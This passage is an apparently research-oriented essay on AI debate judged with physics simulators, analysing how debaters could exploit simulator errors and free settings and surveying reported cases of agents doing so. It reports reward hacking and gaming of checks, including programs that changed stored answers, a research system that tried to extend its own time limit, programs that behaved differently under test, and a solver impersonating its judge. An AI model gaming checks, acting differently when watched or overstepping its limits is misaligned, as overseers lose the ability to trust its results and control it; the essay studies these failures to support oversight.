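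Even without steering, the simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in a single dispute. If questions about one particular building make up a ten-thousandth of ordinary use, the simulator can be wrong about all of them and still easily meet the 1% limit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, reinforcement learning theory supports this concern, because errors in a few situations can make a learner perform almost as badly as possible.

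Measuring the error rate on the induced distribution would avoid this problem. The AISI researchers note that developers can always learn that distribution by watching what the trained debaters ask. The error rate is harder to measure for human judges, because many questions have no independent source of correct answers, whereas somebody can check a simulator's answers by flying the real drone. But the measurement applies only to the debaters as they were when it was made. Further training, a repaired simulator or new top-level questions can all change what the debaters ask it.

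### How far a search can inflate a result

An error rate of 1% is also no obstacle to a debater who can try many scenarios. If the simulator has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each, the chance of meeting at least one error in a search of 500 scenarios is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

Most errors would be useless to the debater, because a usable error has to concern the disputed claim, favour the debater's side and be large enough to change the verdict. If one error in ten is usable, the chance of finding one in 500 scenarios falls to 39%, and the debater needs about 4,600 scenarios to reach 99%. That would still take only about 77 minutes at one second per run.

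Real errors also tend to cluster. A debater could try 500 open-air routes without finding the flaw near walls, but one route near a wall would reveal a whole region of scenarios it could exploit.

Errors do not have to be rare and large for a search to find a misleading result. Suppose that every simulated success rate is slightly off, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of *n* such errors then averages:

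| Scenarios searched | Average size of the largest error in the debater's favour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points |
| 1,000,000 | 24 points |

For a standard deviation σ, this average is never more than σ√(2 ln *n*), so it grows slowly as the search expands. The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Similar scenarios have similar errors, so a thousand variations of one flight give the debater far fewer than a thousand independent chances. But real simulators can have much larger errors than a normal distribution would produce. Under the normal distribution used here, an error of at least 27 points in the debater's favour would occur about once in 30 million scenarios, whereas the hypothetical drone simulator makes an error that large on every flight near a wall.

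Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

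The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to win on merit. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the original article's 0.22 and 0.00 after a reader pointed out an error in Smith and Winkler's simulation model.

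They recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true success rates are normally distributed around *m* with standard deviation τ, and simulator errors have standard deviation σ, the adjusted version of a simulated rate *s* is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m).$$

A judge who expects rates around 85%, with both standard deviations at 5 points, would adjust the 97% near walls to 91%, which is still above 90% and 21 points too high. The adjustment works if the judge knows how large the errors are in the scenarios that debaters choose, but the average error over ordinary use does not measure this. Smith and Winkler's decision maker also wants a good outcome and is harmed by an inflated estimate, whereas a debater benefits from it.

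Robotics has a related concept. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, warn that training a controller in a slightly faulty simulator can produce one that exploits the simulator's errors and might damage the real robot. They call the effect simulation optimisation bias and define it for a trained controller θ_c as

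$$G(\theta_c)=\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta_c,\xi)\right]\ge 0.$$

Here ξ stands for physical parameters such as mass and friction, which vary between versions of the simulator, and *J* is a controller's expected score with those parameters. The first term is the best average score any controller could achieve over all the versions. The second is the average score of the controller that training produced using only a limited number of versions. *G* is therefore the performance the controller loses because it is too closely adapted to the versions it trained on.

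The score seen in training is misleading too. If *Ĵₙ* is the average score over *n* randomly drawn versions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right]\ge\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right].$$

On average, the best score in training is at least as high as the best score any controller can achieve over all the versions. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it applies to debate if θ stands for a debater's proposed scenario rather than a controller. However, *G* compares versions of the simulator with one another, not with the real world. If every version leaves out the airflow near walls, *G* can be zero even when the simulated success rate is 27 points higher than the real one.

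### Choosing the free parameters

Even a simulator without flaws can mislead if an interested party chooses its settings. The operator's question leaves open the gust strength, the wind direction and the number of flights to simulate. It may also leave open the choice of physics engine, and engines differ in their numerical solvers and their models of friction and contact, according to Muratore and colleagues' 2021 review. With five open settings and four reasonable values for each, there are 1,024 ways to set up the simulation for the same dispute.

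Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated how much such freedom can achieve. Statisticians often compare prediction methods by testing them on simulated data. Pawel and colleagues invented a method called AINET, a variant of an established method called the elastic net, and expected it to bring no improvement. They first ran a comparison according to a plan they had registered in advance, and AINET performed virtually the same as the elastic net. Then they made AINET look better in three stages:

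1. They changed how the simulation generated its data, adding a non-linear effect and making most of the variables irrelevant. AINET now beat some competitors under some conditions.
2. They dropped the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET was still hardly any better than that.
3. They reported only the conditions that suited AINET, those with few observed events for each variable.

They could offer a reasonable-sounding excuse for each stage, such as that journals want short articles. They list 20 questionable practices, several of which have a direct equivalent in a drone dispute.

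| Practice in a statistical simulation | Equivalent in the drone dispute |
|---|---|
| Changing how the data arise | Choosing a wind that suits the claim |
| Switching the measure of success | Reporting the average distance from the path instead of the share of flights within a metre |
| Stopping when the result looks good | Ending the simulation after a run of successful flights |
| Choosing the random seed | Choosing a favourable series of gusts |

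A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and here it determines the gusts. Suppose the simulated success rate is really 85% and the judge looks at only 20 flights. In about 40% of such batches, at least 18 flights (90%) will succeed. If A can try five seeds and show the judge the best one, it will find a batch that good 93% of the time. Because this trick depends on chance, the judge can defeat it by running many more flights or by choosing the seed. Running more flights does not help if A chooses the wind, because the success rate in that wind may really be higher.

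Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do such things with malicious intent. People tend to read ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at finding reasons for what they already want to believe. They also note that simulations offer more freedom than real experiments, because repeating one under new conditions takes almost no effort. Their demonstration involved three people trying to mislead, with no opponent to object. An AI debater rewarded for winning across thousands of practice debates has at least as much opportunity to find the same tricks.

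One recommendation is to register a plan before running the simulation, but researchers could experiment until they get the result they want and only then register the plan. A debater with access to the simulator could do the same. To prevent this, the judge could choose the simulator's settings or draw them at random after the debater has committed to its claim.

The last step, presenting a favourable run as typical, works best on a judge who tests only what the debater provides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports this behaviour in language models that judged debates about ARC puzzles, where a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule and worked through the proposer's examples without checking the rule against the new grid. In debates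 about programming problems, some judges mostly restated the debater's claims as if that were a check. A judge with a simulator could make the same mistake as the ARC judges by running only the scenario that A describes. The run would confirm A's figure, but it wouldn't show that the scenario is typical.

### A game to make choices harder to exploit

*Unexploitable search*, a proposal from AISI, tries to stop an AI system from exploiting choices that its task leaves open. The concern is that many answers may earn an equally high reward, and a malicious system could always pick one that also serves a hidden aim. The proposal is a zero-sum game between two players, Alice and Bob:

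1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that marks some possible answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule does not mark her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an unmarked answer that earns a similar reward.

Alice loses if Bob can predict her answer, so she has to vary it. In the simplest case, with a reward of 1 or 0 and unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among all answers that earn the reward. In a drone dispute, an answer could be a choice of free parameters, and the reward could depend on whether they are plausible. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible combinations and A's claim passes in only 50 of them. A always wins if it can choose the combination freely, but wins only 5% of the time if it has to play this game well.

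If the judge can list the 1,000 combinations, the judge can draw one at random and doesn't need a game. The game is meant for cases where nobody can list all the good answers. Rewarding randomness alone would not be enough there, because a system could vary things that don't matter. For example, a programmer's assistant could rename variables, and a debater could reorder the simulated flights while always choosing the same wind.

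The proposal first aims only to keep the probability of a bad answer down to one half. Even this assumes that every bad answer has a good one nearby that earns a similar reward. The AISI researchers say it is unclear whether the game still works for players with limited computing power and data, and they present no experiments. A reader objected in the comments that Bob could just as well mark the good answers, which would push an otherwise honest Alice towards bad ones. Someone replied that this matters little if most high-reward answers are good, since random choice then mostly produces good answers, but conceded that keeping the total probability of bad answers low would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in computer code.

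In a debate about the drone, the assumption fails near walls. There may be a fair wind setting close to every misleading one, but the players can't change the route once A has named it, and the simulator leaves out the same airflow whatever wind they choose.

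## What trained agents have done with flaws in simulated physics

The drone case is invented, but trained agents have exploited real flaws in simulated physics many times. They did this by moving simulated bodies and objects rather than by arguing before a judge, so only some of this evidence applies to debate.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Most of the incidents happened before 2025, and many of the agents were tiny by current standards. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, had 1.6 million parameters, while large language models have many billions.

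### Hide-and-seek between two teams

The closest parallel to debate is a game of hide-and-seek in which one team's gain was the other's loss. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play it in the MuJoCo physics engine. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved among walls, boxes and two ramps. They could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The hiders received a reward of 1 when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

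After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, and 10 million games after that, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not foreseen this "box surfing", according to Quanta Magazine.

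Box surfing works because the agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can push both itself and the box along. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because there is nothing outside the crate to push against. Dharna and colleagues call the flaw a bug in the physics simulator, but Baker and colleagues trace it to the rule for how agents move. If MuJoCo computed the consequences of that rule correctly, the mistake was in the model of a moving body, and verification would not have caught it.

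Other exploits relied on how the engine handled contact between objects. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air, according to Packt Hub's summary of the project.

An early version of the game had no outer boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it (in the published version, 10 points for going outside an 18-metre square). This stopped the running but did not change the movement rule or the contact physics, so the agents could still exploit both. In its post about the project, OpenAI describes such unintended uses of an environment or physics engine as quite common.

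The hiders eventually responded to box surfing by locking every box before they built their shelter. Their average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because a team of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Competition had led the seekers to exploit the flaw and the hiders to find a partial remedy, but neither team was trying to keep the physics accurate. The hiders also exploited a flaw when they pushed ramps through walls, because it helped them win.

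Whether the agents got as far as box surfing also depended on how they were trained. In the full version of the game, with varied rooms and starting positions, the teams went through six stages of strategy. With no walls, fixed starting positions and one agent per team, they went through only two, although nothing suggests that the movement rule was different. Agents trained with small batches of experience didn't even reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. Developers who see no exploitation in a few practice debates therefore can't conclude that the simulator has no exploitable flaws, since agents might still find one with longer or more varied training.

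### A flaw that researchers planted on purpose

In hide-and-seek, the agents found the flaws before the researchers did. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at the games company Electronic Arts planted a flaw deliberately. They built a small game level in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the data that makes an object solid, so a player could walk through it. They then trained an agent that earned a small reward for each move towards a goal and lost the same amount for each move away.

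A scripted agent, which followed a map of the intended routes, never found the gap. The learning agent explored the whole level early in training and eventually walked through the wall, because that was the shortest way to the goal. In a second level, the places where learning agents got stuck revealed all five traps the researchers had hidden. The test system performed about 30,000 game actions per second, which Bergdahl and colleagues equate to 3,000 human players.

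This is good evidence that finding a flaw requires no intent. The agent did not know that walls are supposed to be solid, and its reward depended only on the distance to the goal. The experiment also shows why tests that follow the expected routes can miss a flaw that a reward-seeking agent finds. But this flaw was easy to find, because the missing mesh opened a short cut to the goal and ordinary progress at the task led towards it. The experiment doesn't show how long an agent would take to find a flaw that increases its reward only after many unrewarded steps.

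### StarCraft agents that handed over control

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, introduced in 2019, tests whether separate agents can learn to fight as a team. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. In an early experiment, the rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where the training software controlled them. Outside that area, the game's built-in program took over the units and fought competently.

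Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, gave this account to Dharna and colleagues. The team fixed the problem by changing the software at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. The reward curve had looked like real progress until somebody watched the battles, and a debater's rising win rate could be misleading in the same way.

A physical simulator can have similar limits. Suppose the drone simulator can't handle winds above a certain speed and replaces anything stronger with a mild default value. A debater who wants the drone to succeed would then benefit from proposing a test in a storm. The test would seem severe to the judge, but the simulator would have run it in mild wind.

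### A controller that stopped fireballs from forming

Some simulators learn how a world behaves from recordings instead of calculating it from equations. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one for a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One neural network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the next list. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions.

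In early experiments, the controller scored well by moving in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements could make it fade away. The real game doesn't work this way. The controller had found movements that caused the network to make wrong predictions.

Dharna and colleagues quote two explanations from the original paper. The controller could read the predicting network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. It could also steer into situations that the network predicted unreliably because they differed from its training recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by adding more randomness to the network's predictions, so that the controller could no longer reliably exploit a particular mistake.

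Both explanations matter for a judge who uses a learned simulator. The recordings serve much the same purpose as a domain of validation, and a debater has a reason to propose scenarios they don't cover. Hiding the simulator's internal state would slow a debater's search for errors but not stop it.

### Correct physics and the wrong measure

In some well-known cases, the agent exploited the scoring rule rather than a flaw in the physics. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally, hoping they would learn to walk, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Lehman and colleagues retold this case in a 2020 collection of similar stories. Real towers also move sideways as they fall, so a better physics engine would not have prevented this.

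In another case from that collection, researchers studying evolution in self-copying computer programs wanted to block any mutation that made a program copy itself faster. They tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because programs evolved that detected the test environment's inputs and stopped copying while they were in it. These programs could not reason or plan, but selection kept the ones that behaved differently under test. Debaters could learn to do the same if developers tested them only in debates that looked different from ordinary ones.

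The problem also occurs on physical equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolved circuit that received radio signals instead of generating its own. They also describe a fusion reactor for which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the magnetic coils that hold the hot plasma in place. An early version kept the real plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to run it again, and the team retrained the controller without access to those coils.

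A debater can gain as much from a badly chosen measure as from a flaw in the simulator. A debater who claimed that the first controller could keep the plasma stable would have been right, and an accurate simulator would have confirmed it, but the judge could still have decided badly if the real question was whether to use the controller. In the drone dispute, the share of flights within a metre of the path doesn't measure how close the drone comes to a window or how much battery it uses.

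### Robots that slid along simulated walls

These accounts rarely show how far an exploit distorted the results compared with reality. Kadian and colleagues measured this for robot navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). They scanned a real laboratory in 3D, built a virtual copy from the scan, and ran nine navigation agents in both places. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall and kept going. The agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot could not follow.

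Kadian and colleagues calculated the correlation between the agents' success in simulation and in the real laboratory. A correlation of 1 would mean that real success rises with simulated success in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation was only 0.18. It rose to 0.844 after the researchers tuned the simulator, which included turning off the sliding. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in real success that simulated success accounts for, which rose from about 3% to about 71%.

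Nine agents in one laboratory are a small sample, and settings chosen to fit those agents may fit others less well. Still, before the researchers repaired the flaw that the agents exploited, a judge who used the simulator to decide which of two agents was better would have learned almost nothing about which would succeed in the laboratory. The simulated scores did not reveal the problem, which the researchers found by running real robots.

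### Skills that survived a change of physics engine

Agents do not always depend on the quirks of the simulator they learned in. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained agents on simple tasks in one engine and tested them in another, expecting them to fail. For each combination of task, engine and training method, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed and tested each agent 100 times.

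The table gives some of their results for two pole-balancing tasks, where the highest possible score is 200. Bullet and ODE are physics engines like MuJoCo, and Gym is a version of the task with simple hand-written equations. The last column gives the average score of agents that trained in the test engine from the start.

| Task and training method | Trained in | Tested in | Average score | Average for agents trained there |
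|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, PPO | ODE | Gym | 118 | 193 |
| Cart and pole, PPO | Gym | ODE | 76 | 195 |
| Cart and pole, PPO | Bullet | ODE | 13 | 195 |
| Inverted pendulum, SAC | MuJoCo | Bullet | 130 | 153 |
| Inverted pendulum, SAC | Bullet | MuJoCo | 2.4 | 199 |
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | Bullet | 112 | 182 |
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | Bullet | MuJoCo | 2.4 | 199 |

When tested in Bullet, agents trained with the SAC method in MuJoCo performed about 85% as well as agents trained in Bullet, so they must have learned something about balancing a pole that holds in both engines. Agents trained in Bullet lost almost all of their skill in MuJoCo, and Bullet-trained agents also did badly in the other engines in the rest of these tests.

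This does not show that the agents trained in Bullet were exploiting a flaw. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did not look for exploits, and an agent may also fail in a new engine because that version of the task uses a different mass or motor strength. Good transfer does not prove that an agent learned realistic physics either. With a third training method, agents trained in MuJoCo averaged 17 on the inverted pendulum in MuJoCo but 105 in Bullet, which suggests that the Bullet version is easier. Balancing a pole also gives an agent few chances to exploit flaws, since there are no walls to slide along or boxes to ride.

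Agents with the same training and nearly the same score in their own engine could score very differently in another. Almost all the TD3 agents trained in MuJoCo scored 200 there, but in Bullet their scores ranged from about 75 to 200. A debate judge who saw only the MuJoCo scores therefore could not have told which agents would also do well in Bullet.

### An impossible result that was real

A strange simulated result can also be true. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles of light. The program assembled virtual optics experiments from the equipment in his laboratory and calculated what each would produce. Krenn expected at most nine dimensions of entanglement (roughly the number of linked states the particles could share) from the equipment he allowed, but the program found an arrangement that produced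 ten.

Krenn at first thought this should have been impossible. After discussing it with his supervisor for several days, he realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about. He told Dharna and colleagues that the result led to a new way of describing such experiments, and that several groups have since confirmed some of its predictions in the laboratory.

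A judge who rejected every surprising simulation result would have rejected this one. An honest debater may sometimes have to defend a true claim that looks absurd against a false claim that looks ordinary. In Krenn's case, people could work out why the arrangement produced ten dimensions and check that explanation against known physics, but a judge who sees only a success rate has no explanation to check.

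### What language models add

Reinforcement learning agents usually start without any knowledge of the world. Dharna and colleagues argue that language models can exploit more flaws than such agents, even though they have read a great deal about how things are supposed to work. One of their examples is a 2024 experiment with NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, in which researchers rewarded an agent using a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down.

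The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but it did so by staying on the first level instead of going down to find the Oracle. There it ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster appear to change shape at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Agents trained with earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that rewards based on the language model's knowledge led the agent to explore more of the game, including its rarer rules.

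Knowledge can also keep an agent from exploiting a flaw. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft and then rewarded it for making tools. It found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being made. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players make their basic tools properly, did not develop this habit. The researchers think it knew the proper method well enough to go on to harder and more rewarding tasks, for which a fake tool is useless. A debater that knows physics well might likewise use true arguments instead of exploiting flaws, but only if true arguments win more often.

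Language models that write programs have also interfered with the software that checks them. In FunSearch, a project that searched for new results in mathematics, some programs found the stored correct answer and changed it to make the task easier. In another project, an automated research system reached its two-hour limit for an experiment and tried to extend the limit to four hours instead of speeding up its code. A debater could try something similar if it could submit the program that sets up a simulated flight. The judge could prevent this by accepting only a list of settings, such as a route and a wind speed, and running the simulation on a computer that the debaters can't reach.

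These cases show that systems built on language models exploit faulty checks in games and software. None of them involves a language model finding an error in a simulator of real-world physics, so they are weak evidence about how quickly such a system would notice that a simulator leaves out the airflow near a wall.

### What applies to debate

The agents found these flaws by repeatedly trying things, and training reinforced whatever earned more reward. This is the part that applies most directly to debate, because training would work the same way in practice debates. Competition adds pressure, since each improvement by one side gives the other a reason to look for something new. Box surfing, for example, appeared only after the hiders had locked the ramps away.

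Debaters would get much less practice, however. At one minute per debate and a thousand debates at a time, 380 million debates would take about 264 days, and language models are expensive to run. The hide-and-seek agents needed so many games partly because they began with random movements. A language model starts with far more knowledge, so it could need far fewer attempts, though we can't estimate how many from the hide-and-seek figures.

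Debaters also have more control over the test, because they can name the situation in which the simulator is wrong, whereas a seeker had to drag a box to a ramp and climb onto it before it could exploit the movement rule. The nearest experiment is from 2020, when researchers testing a training method called PAIRED let one agent set the physical conditions for two others. The first agent could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joint while the robot was moving, and its reward grew with the difference between the other two agents' scores. According to Dharna and colleagues, it appeared to tell the two apart, pushing much harder against one and making the task easier for the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it recognised them.

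The agent that set the conditions in PAIRED had the same kind of interest as a debater who proposes the wind for a simulated flight, because its reward depended on who did well in the test. The test stopped being fair, which supports the earlier suggestion that the judge should choose the free parameters.

A more hopeful difference is that a debater's opponent can explain what is wrong. The hiders could lock boxes, but they could not object that nobody can ride a box across a floor by pushing on themselves, because the game had no referee, only a rule about who could see whom. In a debate, B can make this kind of objection, if the rules let it count.

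But the judge can be misled too. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see. In a 2024 project called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. The researchers addressed this by showing the labelling model only the code. A debate judge could similarly look at the simulator's settings and results before reading a debater's description of them.

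Flaws in a debate may also be harder to notice than the ones in these examples. Anyone watching a seeker glide across the floor on a box can see that something is wrong, but a replay of the simulated drone gives no such clue. Reported exploits are probably weighted towards the visible kind, because people can only report exploits they notice.

These cases don't show how often trained agents exploit flaws, because Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for being surprising and do not say how many training runs produced nothing unusual. Hide-and-seek shows that trained competitors can find and use flaws in a physics engine, but not how likely two debaters are to do so with a given simulator. Researchers could test this directly by borrowing the method of Bergdahl and colleagues. They would plant a known flaw in a simulator, train debaters on disputes that the simulator settles, and count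 how often false claims that depend on the flaw win.

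## Whether the opposing debater can expose the flaw

Debater A faces an equally capable opponent, B. If the two are copies of the same network, B has the same knowledge of flight near walls and of where the simulator errs. The game is zero-sum, so B loses its reward whenever A gets a false claim past the judge. B also has the easier job, because one objection that convinces the judge is enough to defeat A's claim. If a false simulation result is easier to refute than to defend, training should teach B to expose A's exploits and teach A that they no longer win.

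B gains nothing by pointing out a flaw when the simulator's answer is final, as in the 2023 protocol. Pointing it out could help B if the judge heard B's objections and A's replies and could rule against the simulator.

### What the opponent can show a judge

B can check whether the simulated motion creates energy from nothing. With a time step of a tenth of a second, the stone from the earlier example falls 4.41 metres in one second. It then has 48.0 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, but gravity supplies only 43.2 joules over that distance, so the other 4.8 joules are numerical error. For a drone, B must also count the energy that the motors add and the air removes, but the total must still balance. A similar check on momentum would have exposed box surfing, in which agents sped up although nothing outside the box pushed them.

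B can also repeat the run with a shorter time step. Halving the stone's step changes the distance from 4.41 to 4.655 metres. The error in this simple scheme is proportional to the step, so B can even estimate the exact answer:

$$2\times 4.655-4.41=4.90.$$

If changing only the time step changes the answer, the judge knows the first answer was inaccurate. If the simulation is of a drone in gusty weather, both runs should use the same gusts, because chance differences could otherwise look like numerical error.

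The opposing debater could also object that nobody has tested the simulator in the disputed conditions. Suppose its developers compared it only with real flights that stayed at least five metres from any building, and the disputed route passes within one metre. The route is then outside the simulator's domain of validation, so the judge has much less reason to trust the 97% success rate, even though it could still be correct.

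B's strongest evidence would be a similar case with a known result. Suppose the drone strayed more than a metre from its path on three of ten recorded real flights past another building, and the simulator predicts 97% success for those flights too. If that prediction were right, three or more failures in ten would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

Only the last two objections help expose missing airflow near walls, because a simulator that leaves it out can still conserve energy perfectly and give 97% at every time step. Even if B is as clever as A, it needs information from outside the simulator to expose this flaw, such as flight records or perhaps a second simulator.

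### Evidence from trained opponents

The best evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

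Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near that peak.

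The critic had to train alongside the solver. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not train with it gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic. This supports the idea that B can keep up with A's exploits if both train together.

But the judge in this experiment used no outside tool, so the errors were its own. The problem and the text contained everything it needed to check a solution, so a critic could point to an unjustified step and the judge could work through it. By contrast, a judge could not work out how air moves near a wall just by rereading the text.

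*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Its experiments used five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC puzzles, without training the debaters. In three pairs, a critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, debate made no difference. The judge in one of those two pairs checked the work in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

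Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense for simulators. B may well know better than the judge when a run is wrong. It's less clear that the judge can check B's objection. The judge has to weigh a precise figure from millions of simulated flights against an argument about air that the judge can't test. Kenton and colleagues also found that training a critic to convince the judge of the truth was slow, even when they used the correct answers to reward it. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately, so it could recognise the truth more easily than persuade the judge of it.

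A human judge might do better than a weaker AI model, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. But human evaluators have biases that can cause systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*. A person who already trusts the simulator may discount an objection to it.

### When neither debater knows why the run is wrong

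B may know that a result is false without knowing why. For instance, it may have read that drones often fail near buildings but not know whether the simulator has the wrong thrust, wind or control delay. B then loses if the judge expects it to name the mistake.

Debate had this problem long before anyone considered simulators. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the original debate protocol with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

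Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this problem with prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But to find out which one, B would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

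The prover-estimator protocol lets debater B express doubt without locating the error. Suppose debater A says the simulated success rate is right because four parts of the simulator are right: the airframe, the rotors, the wind and the control software. Both debaters know that exactly one part is wrong, but neither knows which. B gives each part a 75% chance of being right. A must pick a part and say whether B's figure is too high or too low. If A picks at random, says "too low" and an accurate check follows, A gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four. On average, A therefore gains nothing by hiding the error.

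Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can do this with a limited amount of extra computing compared with A. The amount depends heavily on the number of parts, *q*, because their bound includes the factor

$$q\,2^{3q}.$$

For four parts this is about 16,000, but for twenty it is about 2 × 10¹⁹. So A would have to split a complicated simulator into a few parts at a time, over several rounds.

An honest A also needs the stability condition, and simulations are a difficult case for it. If the result is right only when all four parts are right, an error probability of ε in each part can add up to 4ε in the conclusion. The stability number ρ is then 4. After *d* levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest A an average payoff of at least

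$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1/256. If each level has ten parts that all have to be right, it is 1/10,000. The number of practice debates needed for a useful training signal grows similarly, roughly in proportion to ρ to the power *d*. In the paper's drug example, ρ stays at 4 however many studies there are, but when every part has to be right, ρ grows with the number of parts.

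An unstable argument does not give a dishonest A an advantage, because B can still win by assigning low probabilities. However, B may also defeat a true claim that depends on many parts at once. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem. The corrected definition limits the chance of error in each part separately.

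The protocol solves the problem of finding a flaw but doesn't fix a flawed oracle. If the final check is a run of the faulty simulator, A can still win by claiming that B's 75% estimates are too low. The UK AI Security Institute also treats these problems separately in its outline of a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe), where debate needs both a way to avoid obfuscated arguments and human input that reliably rewards correct answers. A simulator that replaces the human would have to meet the second requirement.

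### The same objections against a correct run

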